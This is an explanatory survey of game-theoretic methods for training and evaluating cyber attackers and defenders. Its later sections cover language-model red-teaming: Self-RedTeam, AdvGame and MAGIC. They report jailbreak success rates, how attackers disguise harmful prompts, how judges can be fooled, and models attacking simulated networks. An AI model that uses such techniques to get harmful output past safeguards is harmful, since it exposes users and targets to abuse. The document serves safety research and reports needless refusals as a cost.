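Researchers have used empirical game-theoretic analysis on simulated computer networks for more than a decade. Early studies compared hand-written strategies. Later ones trained attackers and defenders against each other using double oracle or policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

### Hand-written strategies

Moving-target defence keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Moving Target Defense* (Prakash and Wellman, 2015) models this as a contest for ten servers over 1,000 time steps. The attacker probes servers, and each failed probe makes the next one more likely to capture the server. The defender can reimage a server, which removes the attacker and erases its progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. The defender can't tell whether a probe succeeded, and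 in some versions of the game it detects only some of the probes.

Both players earn points for servers that are in the state they want, and they need a minimum share of the servers to earn much. The attacker loses points for each probe, and the defender loses points for downtime. Prakash and Wellman tested 12 attackers and 20 defenders, including defenders that reimage servers at regular intervals and others that reimage after a certain number of probes. They simulated all 240 pairs in each of 43 versions of the game, most of which had several equilibria.

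If the defender cared only about keeping the attacker out, there was always an equilibrium in which it reimaged its servers so often that the attacker gave up. But this kept the servers offline much of the time. A defender that also needed the servers running could still deter attacks in many versions of the game if it detected every probe. When it missed some probes and each side needed at least half the servers, the only equilibria found were ones in which the attacker dominated or the two sides fought constantly. A defender that does well with perfect detection may therefore be a poor choice for a real network.

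The Michigan group found similar variation in *Moving Target Defense against DDoS Attacks* (Wright and colleagues, 2016), which studied attacks that flood a service with traffic. The best strategies differed considerably across 41 versions of the game. In *Multi-Stage Attack Graph Security Games* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), the players compete on an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder can take through a network. The attacker chooses exploits to try, and the defender chooses points to protect. The paper's more sophisticated hand-written strategies beat several simpler ones.

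Wright, Wang and Wellman (2019) then replaced the hand-written strategies with trained ones in *Iterated Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*. After dozens of rounds of training against the current equilibrium, the resulting mixed strategies were far stronger than those published earlier for the attack-graph game. The researchers also introduced history-aware training, in which a new policy trains first against the current equilibrium and then against opponents that include some from recent rounds. This lowered regret at each stage of training.

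The D3 and D4 example from the section on training targets shows why this can help. Ordinary training favours D4 because A1 is missing from the current equilibrium. Against that equilibrium, the breach rate is 34.2% for D4 and 38.3% for D3. But A1 had half the weight in the previous equilibrium, against which the rates are 60% for D4 and 30% for D3. If the two equilibria count equally, the average is 47.1% for D4 and 34.2% for D3, so the company chooses D3.

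*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) also used reinforcement learning within double oracle for moving-target defence, with deep Q-learning as the oracle for both attacker and defender. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each available action.

### Several learning algorithms per side

By the early 2020s, researchers had published many learned defenders for the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions in simulated network defence. In CAGE Challenge 2, one defender protects a network from one attacker. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) compared the submitted defenders and found that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a higher-level policy directs lower-level ones, worked best. It also found that the defenders' strategies varied with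 the attacker they faced. The organisers ranked entries by their performance against the same scripted attackers that entrants had used for training.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied double oracle to CAGE Challenge 2 and CAGE Challenge 4, the benchmark that Rice and colleagues later audited. They treated both as zero-sum games. The simulators have to be modified before a defender can train against an attacker that also learns, which may be one reason few researchers had tried it. Palmer and colleagues point out that a defender often can't update its policy after deployment, so it has to be ready for new attackers beforehand.

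Published defenders differ in more than their learning algorithm. Many come with hand-written code that simplifies the simulator's observations or stores important information from earlier in the contest. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which combination will produce the best response to a given attacker. The researchers therefore developed the multiple response oracles algorithm, which changes the usual double-oracle round as follows:

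1. Each side trains a response with every one of its learning methods, all against the other side's current mixture.
2. The best response on each side determines how much that side could gain by switching. The algorithm stops if the sum of the two gains is small enough.
3. Otherwise, all the responses enter the table, including the weaker ones. The evaluator simulates the missing pairs and solves the table again.

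The convergence guarantee is unchanged, because each set of responses includes the best one found. Using several methods can also make the search more thorough. In the earlier exploitability bound, δ is the amount by which a trained response falls short of the true best response. If one method never learns to probe the network and another does, δ is the second method's shortfall.

The extra methods make each round take more computation. Ten rounds with one method per side, starting from one policy each, produce an 11-by-11 table with 121 policy pairs. With two methods per side, the table is 21 by 21, with 441 pairs, and each round needs twice as many training runs.

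To compare the learning methods, an evaluator can apply the removal test from the previous section to all of one method's defenders at once.

### Using old policies to speed up training

A defender in these simulators often receives its largest penalty when the attacker reaches an important server, many steps after the original intrusion, so it has to work out which earlier decision was the mistake. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but a badly designed bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, simulated footballers stopped trying to score when researchers rewarded them for passing.

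Palmer and colleagues used a form of shaping that avoids this problem. It assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a bonus whenever the situation changes from *s* to *s*′:

bonus = κ(γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*))

Here κ sets the size of the bonus, and γ is the discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose both equal 1. The defender's potential is 0 when the network is clean, −2 when the attacker controls an employee's computer and −6 when it controls a company server. The defender then receives −4 as soon as the attacker moves from the computer to the server, and +4 if it forces the attacker back to the computer.

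A defender can't gain by repeatedly letting the attacker in and removing it, because the potential-based bonuses for those changes cancel out. If the defender instead received four points for every clean-up and lost nothing when the attacker advanced, it could do well by allowing more intrusions. Over a whole contest, the potential-based bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is set to zero, this total is the same for every policy, so the best response doesn't change.

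The shaping is only useful if the potential reflects how good each situation is. In double oracle, earlier policies can provide this information, because many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function that estimates the future reward from each situation. Palmer and colleagues convert each earlier policy's estimates to a common scale and average them using the player's current equilibrium weights. If policies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a situation standardised values of −1.5 and −0.5, its potential is −1.2.

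They found that training with this potential could produce significantly stronger defenders than training without it. A poor potential does not change which policy is best, but it can slow learning and, in practice, could affect which policy the learner finds. Estimates from earlier attackers may be unreliable in situations those attackers never reached, which is where a new kind of attack is likely to occur.

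The researchers also shortened rounds by starting new policies from copies of existing ones, which they chose with the help of the equilibrium weights. In CAGE Challenge 2, however, the process converged only after additional full-length rounds with attackers that started from random neural networks. An evaluator who uses copied attackers should therefore finish with some that start from scratch.

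### Interpreting lower exploitability

Palmer and colleagues report that attackers trained against the final defenders struggled to find new successful tactics. Miles gives figures from two simulators in *AI vs. AI*, a poster about UK defence research that includes this project. Exploitability here means only the attacker's gain from switching to a newly trained response.

| Simulator | How the attacker learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
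|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two rows aren't comparable because the simulators use different payoff scales. In PrimAITE, a new attacker could still gain something at the end, but 81% less than at the start. In CAGE Challenge 2, the new attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers already in the table.

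True regret can't be negative, because the attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain zero. Apart from sampling noise, the negative number therefore means that a best response would have scored at least 12.5 points more than the one the final search found, so δ must be at least 12.5. Palmer and colleagues allow for an imperfect search by calling the worst-case opponent resource-bounded.

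A fall in exploitability also doesn't prove that the defender improved. In the original breach table, suppose the company always runs D2 and the attacker always uses A2, which succeeds 20% of the time. Switching to A1 would raise that to 60%, so the attacker's regret is 40 percentage points. If the attacker switches, its regret falls to zero, but the company is still running D2 and suffers three times as many breaches.

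Double oracle strengthens both sides, so part of the fall in the table could come from better attackers in the current mixture. A more direct test would train new attackers against the first and last defender mixtures, with the same budget for each, and compare the defender's losses. The new attackers' struggles are still useful evidence, because those attackers trained specifically to beat the final defenders.

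### A simulator with work to protect

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) is a simulator in which the defender also has to keep an organisation working. Computers generate jobs, each with a value, a duration and a list of required software or hardware. If a computer can't run its job, it looks for another that it can reach. A reset takes a computer offline for a while and loses recent work, so a defender that keeps resetting machines is penalised for the interruption.

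At each time step, the attacker can probe for information, use an exploit or wait. The defender can:

- deploy or adjust an anomaly detector
- probe devices outside the organisation
- save a device's state
- reset a device to a saved state
- change a device's configuration, for example by updating its software
- cut a connection or remove a device from the network

The attacker starts without knowing the network's layout, and the defender doesn't know which devices the attacker has compromised. In their game, Prakash and Wellman set the probability that the defender would notice a probe. CyGym instead uses a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like before the attack begins. Probes and exploits create additional traffic, so a more aggressive attacker may be easier to detect. A defender that waits longer to deploy the detector collects more training data but risks including malicious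 traffic in it.

The payoffs are roughly:

- attacker's payoff = value of compromised devices − cost of attacks
- defender's payoff = value of completed work − cost of defensive actions − value of compromised devices to the attacker

The game is general-sum because the attacker doesn't necessarily gain when the defender loses work. The earlier method of converting a general-sum game to zero-sum doesn't apply here, because the defender's losses depend on the attacker's strategy. An attack can interrupt work directly or trigger alerts that lead to resets.

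Training a best response is difficult because an action can target any set of devices. With 30 devices there are more than a billion possible sets, and the player must also choose what to do to them. DOAR, the algorithm in Lanier and Vorobeychik's *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), is a version of double oracle that looks for an improved response without checking every action. One neural network, the actor, outputs a list of numbers that the program translates into possible actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the long-term reward of each action. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the selection as a beam search, which builds candidates in stages and keeps only the most promising at each stage. The search can therefore discard an effective combination if its first part looks unpromising.

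### Unknown vulnerabilities

CyGym also models zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities the defender doesn't know about. Game theory normally assumes that both players know what the other can do, so a secret attack is hard to model. Lanier and Vorobeychik solve this by starting the game with a random draw of exploits. Both players know the probability distribution, but only the attacker sees which exploits it received. After the attacker uses a secret exploit and the defender discovers and analyses it, the exploit becomes known to both.

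The defender can then prepare for attacks in general without knowing which one it will face. In an invented example, patching known vulnerabilities gives a breach rate of 10% if the attacker has no secret exploit and 90% if it has one, while dividing the network into isolated sections gives 40% either way. If the attacker has a secret exploit with probability *z*, patching has an average breach rate of 0.1 + 0.8*z*, so patching is better when *z* is below 37.5% and isolation is better when it is above.

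The verdict depends on an unknown probability, so an evaluator should repeat the analysis with several values. The range of exploits is also limited. The simulator takes them from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and hides some from the defender. Even the hidden exploits resemble vulnerabilities that people have already found, so the simulation leaves out attacks that work in entirely new ways.

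Lanier and Vorobeychik used the simulator to study Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that US agencies say has compromised American critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. They also varied the importance of productive work and the attacker's supply of zero-days. The equilibrium strategies for both sides tended to do better than simple hand-written ones. This comparison is a fairly easy test because a simple strategy doesn't adapt to the defender's weaknesses. Lanier and colleagues later used CyGym to test their method for choosing which attacker-defender pairs to simulate.

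### Networks with thousands of devices

DOAR considers actions on every device, which becomes impractical in a large network. MetaDOAR, from the 2026 paper, adds a filter that selects a few devices at each step and lets DOAR act only on those. For a network of *M* devices, the number selected is

*k* = max{1, α⌈log₁₀(max(10, *M*))⌉},

where α is a setting chosen by the researchers and the brackets round up. With α = 10, the filter selects 20 devices from a network of 100, 30 from a network of 1,000 and 50 from a network of 20,000. A two-hundredfold increase in network size therefore increases the number of devices to consider only two and a half times.

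The filter describes each device by a random identifier, its number of connections and whether it is visible or under the attacker's control. One neural network converts this description into a vector, and another does the same for the player's observation of the whole network. The device's score is based on the product of the two vectors. The program selects the visible devices with the highest scores.

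MetaDOAR also stores the critic's recent estimates, so it doesn't have to recalculate the value of an action when little has changed. After an action, it discards only the estimates for the part of the network around it, where devices may have been affected.

Lanier and Vorobeychik report that MetaDOAR earned higher payoffs than competing methods on large networks, without a sharp increase in memory use or training time. At 20,000 devices, other multi-agent learning methods either ran out of memory or took orders of magnitude longer to choose an action. This is strong evidence that the filter makes very large networks feasible. The payoffs are weaker evidence of security, because they depend on the opponent and don't show how much a new attacker could gain.

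The paper also bounds the payoff a player can lose by using the filter. Suppose that at every decision, the best action the filter allows has a long-run value within ε of the best action overall. If the player always chooses the best allowed action, its total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10 points. If a player can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, the maximum total is 100, so small losses at each decision could add up to a tenth of the payoff range.

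This result assumes that the player knows the exact value of every allowed action and can work out the state of the network from its observations. It also requires a value for ε, which an evaluator can't measure without checking the devices the filter left out.

The filter could leave out important devices. It learns to give high scores to groups of devices that the player selected when rewards were high, whether or not those devices caused the rewards. It also learns from the reward at the current step, so a neglected computer may not score highly if it gives an attacker access to a valuable server much later.

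The attacker uses the same kind of filter, so both sides could ignore the same computer. The payoff table would then include no attacks through that computer, and the defender would appear safe. To check for this, an evaluator could train the final attackers without a filter on a smaller network, or choose their target devices at random on the full network.

Unlike CyGym's original game, MetaDOAR's version is zero-sum, so it must either ignore the work lost in a reset or count that loss as a gain for the attacker. As the earlier downtime example showed, this kind of choice can change which defender is best.

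### Hidden control of a resource

The simulator in *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) extends FlipIt, a 2013 game in which two players compete to control a resource, such as a password or a server. The simulator does not model a network. A player can take control at any time with a move called a flip, which deducts points from its score. Neither player automatically finds out when the other has moved, so a defender may not know that it has lost control.

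PoolFlip allows several resources and adds a check, which shows who controls a resource without changing who controls it. At every step, each player can do nothing, or flip or check one resource, so a game with *R* resources gives each player 1 + 2*R* actions. In practice, a defender's flip could mean restoring a server from a clean copy, and a check could mean reading its logs. The game usually deducts more from a player's score for a flip than for a check.

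A player's reward at each step is the value of the resources it controls minus a penalty for its action. If a resource is worth 1 point per step and each flip subtracts 5, a player that flips at every step may keep control but loses 4 points per step. If it flips every ten steps and still keeps control, it gains an average of 0.5 points per step. The best timing depends on when the opponent moves, which the player has to infer from occasional checks.

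The researchers wrote several simple strategies for each side. Some flip at regular intervals or in bursts, and one becomes more likely to flip the longer it has waited. Others react to the opponent, for example by flipping more often when the opponent is aggressive. The researchers then used PSRO to train defenders against a mixture of opponents. They compared this method, called Flip-PSRO, with iterated best response, which trains each new policy only against the opponent's latest one. These are the average rewards:

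| Defender | Opponents in the training pool | Opponents not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-PSRO | 31 | 32 |
| Iterated best response | 23 | 14 |
| Best hand-written strategy | 13.8 | – |

Flip-PSRO earned 35% more than iterated best response against familiar opponents and more than twice as much against unfamiliar ones. Iterated best response also trains over repeated rounds, so Flip-PSRO's advantage is less likely to come only from having several generations of policies. Comparisons within each column are more reliable than comparisons between the two, because the columns involve different opponents. Flip-PSRO's score of 32 therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar opponents were slightly easier.

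The unfamiliar opponents were also hand-written strategies. They hadn't trained against the final defenders and didn't look for the defenders' weaknesses. The result shows that the defenders can handle some variation in attack patterns, but it doesn't show how they would do against an attacker that studied them.

Unusually, Cadet and colleagues let the payoff table record how often a player controls more of the resource than its opponent, even though their policies train to maximise reward. They found that solving this table helped the defenders keep a high level of control while still earning good rewards. It also means that the training target isn't an equilibrium of the game the policies are learning to play. Suppose one defender keeps control 90% of the time and earns 5 points, while another keeps control 60% of the time and earns 30. The first ranks higher in a table based on control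 but lower in one based on reward. An evaluator who uses different measures for training and for solving the table should calculate regret separately for each.

### How independent the test attackers are

PoolFlip has the clearest comparison between training against a mixture of opponents and training against one opponent at a time, and training against the mixture worked better. Wright and colleagues' history-aware training also supports using a mixture, since adding recent opponents to the current equilibrium lowered regret. The double-oracle results on CAGE Challenge 2 are consistent with this, but they don't separate the benefit of training against many attackers from the benefit of more training.

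The tests differ in whether the attacker is new to the defender and whether it adapts to the defender:

| Study | Test attackers | New to the defender? | Adapted to the defender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 rankings | Scripted attackers from training | No | No |
| Palmer and colleagues | Newly trained attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Cadet and colleagues | Hand-written attackers left out of training | Yes | No |

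Palmer and colleagues' attackers are the most demanding because they can look for weaknesses in the final defenders. But they come from the same process as the training attackers, with the same simulator and actions, and some start as copies of earlier policies. If that process can't produce a certain attack, the defender won't face it in training or in the test. Using several learning methods per side reduces this risk, particularly if the evaluator reserves one for the final test.

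The hand-written attackers in PoolFlip are more independent of the learning process, but the same researchers also wrote the training pool. Attackers from a different research group would be a better check. The strongest test would give an outside group the final defender and unlimited simulated contests against it, but no access to the attackers it trained with.

The test network can also be too similar to the training network. Miles describes a separate project in which GPT-4 generated 80 artificial networks averaging 24 computers each. Defenders trained on more of these networks did better on ones they hadn't seen. Low exploitability on a single network doesn't guarantee good performance on others, because an attacker that finds nothing to exploit there may still succeed when the connections change. An evaluator can make this variation part of the game by drawing a new network for each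 contest, as CyGym's random network generator allows, and can keep some networks out of training for the final test.

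## Results with language models as attackers and defenders

Language models can write policies as code, or stand in for the machines under attack, as in the Agentic Network Security Game. They can also be the players, and researchers who use them this way differ in how they use game theory. Some build a payoff table for attacking and defending models and solve the game it defines, which is empirical game-theoretic analysis. Others train one attacker and one defender against each other and borrow the word "equilibrium" for the point where they hope training will end. Others run one model against another and report which one won.

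### The Red Teaming Game

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe their Red Teaming Game as the first game-theoretic treatment of red teaming for language models. A red-team model tries to get a toxic reply from a blue-team model over several turns of conversation, while the blue team tries to stay helpful and harmless.

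They wanted to avoid the narrow attacks that an attacker learns when it trains against a fixed target. In an example they cite, 55% of such an attacker's prompts asked about stealing and another 23% about killing. A developer who fixed those two weaknesses would know little about the target's other weaknesses.

Ma and colleagues use a solver that works like policy-space response oracles (PSRO), with language models as the policies and a bonus for diverse attacks. They report that the attackers and defenders both improved and that the attacks became more varied. They also found that the game resembles a spinning top, with many middling strategies that beat one another in cycles and few strategies at the top. A population is useful in such a game because a new attacker may beat the latest defender but lose to an older one.

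The paper guarantees convergence to an approximate equilibrium, but nobody knows how to measure how far a trained language model falls short of a best response.

A mixture of defenders is also awkward to use in a chat service. The service could pick a model at random for each conversation, but an attacker who fails can start another. At the equilibrium of the original breach table, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, so an attacker who makes five attempts succeeds at least once 92% of the time. If attackers can retry in practice, the payoff should cover the whole series of attempts.

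### One model playing both sides

Later researchers mostly stopped using populations. In Self-RedTeam, the method introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both attacker and defender. In each round, the model first rewrites a prompt as the attacker, either disguising a harmful request or making a benign one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it writes.

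A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If both amounts are 1, its rewards are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
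| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also receives a bonus for preserving the original prompt's intent, and both roles receive a bonus for following the required format. Without the benign prompts, the defender could win by refusing every prompt.

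The researchers trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the Qwen models with automated attacks not used in training. The success rate of one attack, PAIR, against the largest Qwen model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The smaller improvement isn't surprising, since each training contest is a single exchange.

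Self-play also kept the attacks varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, it used one tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

Safety training can make a model less useful. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4o's, self-play alone lowered the largest model's score from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary training on helpful answers raised it to 38.1%. Llama's score fell from 24.7% to 21.4% even with this added training.

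Self-RedTeam trains each role only against the model's current version of the other role, so it risks the same cycling as other forms of self-play. It is not empirical game-theoretic analysis, because it never estimates or solves a payoff table.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. In the theorem, an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. This reward is simpler than the one used in training.

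The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's payoff to −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff can't be higher than −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching and the two players weren't in equilibrium.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantees safety only in expectation. They are right if the defender randomises its replies, as language models often do. Suppose the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. If it did, the defender would reply unsafely one-third of the time and give a helpful reply worth 0.5 the rest of the time. The defender's average reward on that prompt would also be 0, so the attacker has no reason to start sending it. The defender never sees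 the prompt, so it has no reason to change either, and the pair is in equilibrium even though the defender would sometimes answer that prompt unsafely.

*MAGIC* treats the contest as sequential and uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If each prompt has at least one safe reply, a defender that always picks a best reply will never pick an unsafe one. This closes the gap, but largely by assuming that the defender replies optimally to every prompt. The proof does not depend on what the attacker does, whereas in training the defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

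The objection is also weaker against the rewards Self-RedTeam uses. In the table above, the defender can earn 2 on every prompt, so its equilibrium payoff is 2. If it averaged less on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. An average of 2 is possible only if every reply earns 2, so even an ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out unsafe replies.

Both theorems assume that a safe reply always exists. In a chat, a refusal is usually safe, but an agent halfway through a server migration may have no safe option, since stopping could do as much damage as continuing.

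"Safe" also means safe according to the judge. If an attacker disguises a request so well that the judge considers both the prompt and the harmful answer harmless, the answer earns 2 and a refusal earns 0, so the equilibrium defender would give the harmful answer.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned to score well with WildGuard. When they trained with a different judge and tested with WildGuard, 8 of 11 safety measures were better than after training with WildGuard. Wen and colleagues have since re-tested the released 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with their own judges, as have Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Each table cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

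| Test | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 44.4 → 31.9 | 45.0 → 37.2 |

Most of the improvement holds up, but on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts from the internet, neither group found a meaningful one.

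Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium. The results suggest that it didn't. By the end of training, the judge rated nearly all of the defender's replies harmless, yet about half of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked against the 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker could have written similar prompts but had not learned to, so its shortfall from a best response, δ, was still large.

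### Separate models for attack and defence

Paulus and colleagues argue that one model shouldn't play both attacker and defender, because a defender that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a prompt as the wrong type, either by complying with a harmful prompt or by deflecting a benign one. Deflecting means steering the user to safe, related information. The judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them.

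These are the success rates of attacks aimed directly at each version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's trained attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

GCG uses the model's internal weights and produces unreadable text, a kind of attack that AdvGame doesn't train against. GCG succeeds more than twice as often as the attacker that AdvGame's defender trained with, so the training attacker was far from a best response among all possible prompts.

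The comparison with Self-RedTeam doesn't control for computing power. Liu and colleagues trained each model for two to four hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame was trained for up to 48 hours on sixteen GPUs of the same type.

AdvGame largely preserved usefulness. Qwen's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, though its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 27.6. Refusals were a bigger problem for Llama, which answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's benign but suspicious-looking prompts before AdvGame training and only 69.9% after.

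*MAGIC* also uses separate models but keeps the zero-sum reward for safety and refusals. An ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. They then trained the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learned. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3% and TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%. That model's general ability changed little, but the 14-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

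Multi-turn attacks remained effective against the *MAGIC* model. X-Teaming tried ten strategies for each harmful request, and at least one worked for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%. Of the individual attack prompts, 43.0% succeeded. A payoff table based on single attempts would therefore understate a persistent attacker's success rate by about half.

*MAGIC*'s reward also has a loophole that its theorem doesn't cover. The original prompt determines whether the defender should refuse, but the attacker isn't penalized for changing the prompt's meaning, so it can turn a benign prompt into a harmful one. If the harm and refusal rewards are the same size, the defender then scores 0 whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, and any score of at least 0 counts as safe under the theorem.

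Wen and colleagues came close to an empirical game when they tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, using 320 harmful requests. They concluded from the resulting heat map, which is a payoff table, that the two sides had gradually reached an equilibrium. But they didn't solve the game. Solving it would show whether the final defender is the best choice or whether an earlier one deserves some weight because it handles certain attackers better. They also didn't train a new attacker against a solution, so the heat map could also be stable because the attacker had stopped learning.

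### How much a learning attacker helps

All three groups also trained a defender against attacks that didn't adapt. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that succeeded and the percentage of its suspicious-looking benign prompts that the defender answered. All three groups used WildJailbreak's plain prompts for training.

| Method | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, learning attacker | Benign answered, fixed attacks | Benign answered, learning attacker |
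|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.5 | – | 94.4 |
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | 12.7 | 19.8 | 91.6 | 96.8 |

Training the defender against a learning attacker led to fewer successful attacks in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC it led to more, but the defender also answered more benign prompts and scored 33.2% instead of 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2. An evaluator has to decide how much needless refusals matter relative to successful attacks before calling either version of the defender better.

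In AdvGame, other design choices mattered more than using an attacker that learns. When the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. It rose to 49.5% when the researchers generated training examples with the latest models instead of a moving average of recent versions.

### Model against model on a network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put language models on both sides of a simulated network intrusion. Neither side trained against the other. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked for an hour and tried to collect flags, which are files hidden on the target machines. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own hardware.

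| Defence | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The two defending models had the same results, apart from a difference of one flag in one placement on the larger network.

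An evaluator could turn the smaller network into an empirical game with seven defenders: no defence, and each of the two models in three arrangements. With Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as attackers, the table has 14 cells. The experiments cover all seven cells for Opus but only one for alias2-mini, the smaller model, which found nothing when it attacked the undefended network.

The six empty cells probably matter little, since alias2-mini is a weak attacker. A more important omission is an attacker that has studied the defence. With only one serious attacker, solving the game just means choosing the defender with the best score, as in an ordinary benchmark. An attacker that knew one agent controlled every machine might attack that agent. When blocked attackers started to target the defender's machine, the researchers told them it was out of bounds.

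The payoffs are also incomplete because they don't count downtime. On the larger network, the defenders that lost no flags had made every server unreachable, which a real company would count as an outage. The study does record the cost of running the defending agents, which on the same network was $1.31 for a single Opus agent controlling everything and $63 for 30 separate ones.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that results vary between runs and that a single run isn't enough. With one run, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error wider than the whole payoff range. The 30 flags don't count as 30 independent runs, because one break-in can expose many of them.

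The experiments also included two networks that were more realistic, supplied by a company that runs military exercises, and the defender had a 30-minute head start on both. On one, a business network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. Against Opus 4.6, it compromised six and needed twelve hours. Against alias2-mini, it again compromised 11, and the defender locked itself out during the run.

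On the other network, the attacker took over no machines against either defender, compared with 16 without a defender. But the 16 took about 48 hours of attacks over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted about seven and five hours. In an undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took over only three. In the alias2-mini run, the model had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and existing security measures, such as strong passwords, provided most of the protection.

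### Evaluations with no defender

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses simulated networks to test how far a model can carry an attack by itself. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The tests therefore provide payoffs only for games in which the defender does nothing.

The strongest models have little room left to improve on fixed tests with no opponent. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed a 32-step attack. Its *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a Claude Mythos model completed all of the institute's attack simulations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Anthropic's score of 93% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench, which also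 consists of fixed hacking challenges with no opponent.

### Scoring a model's defence by exploitability

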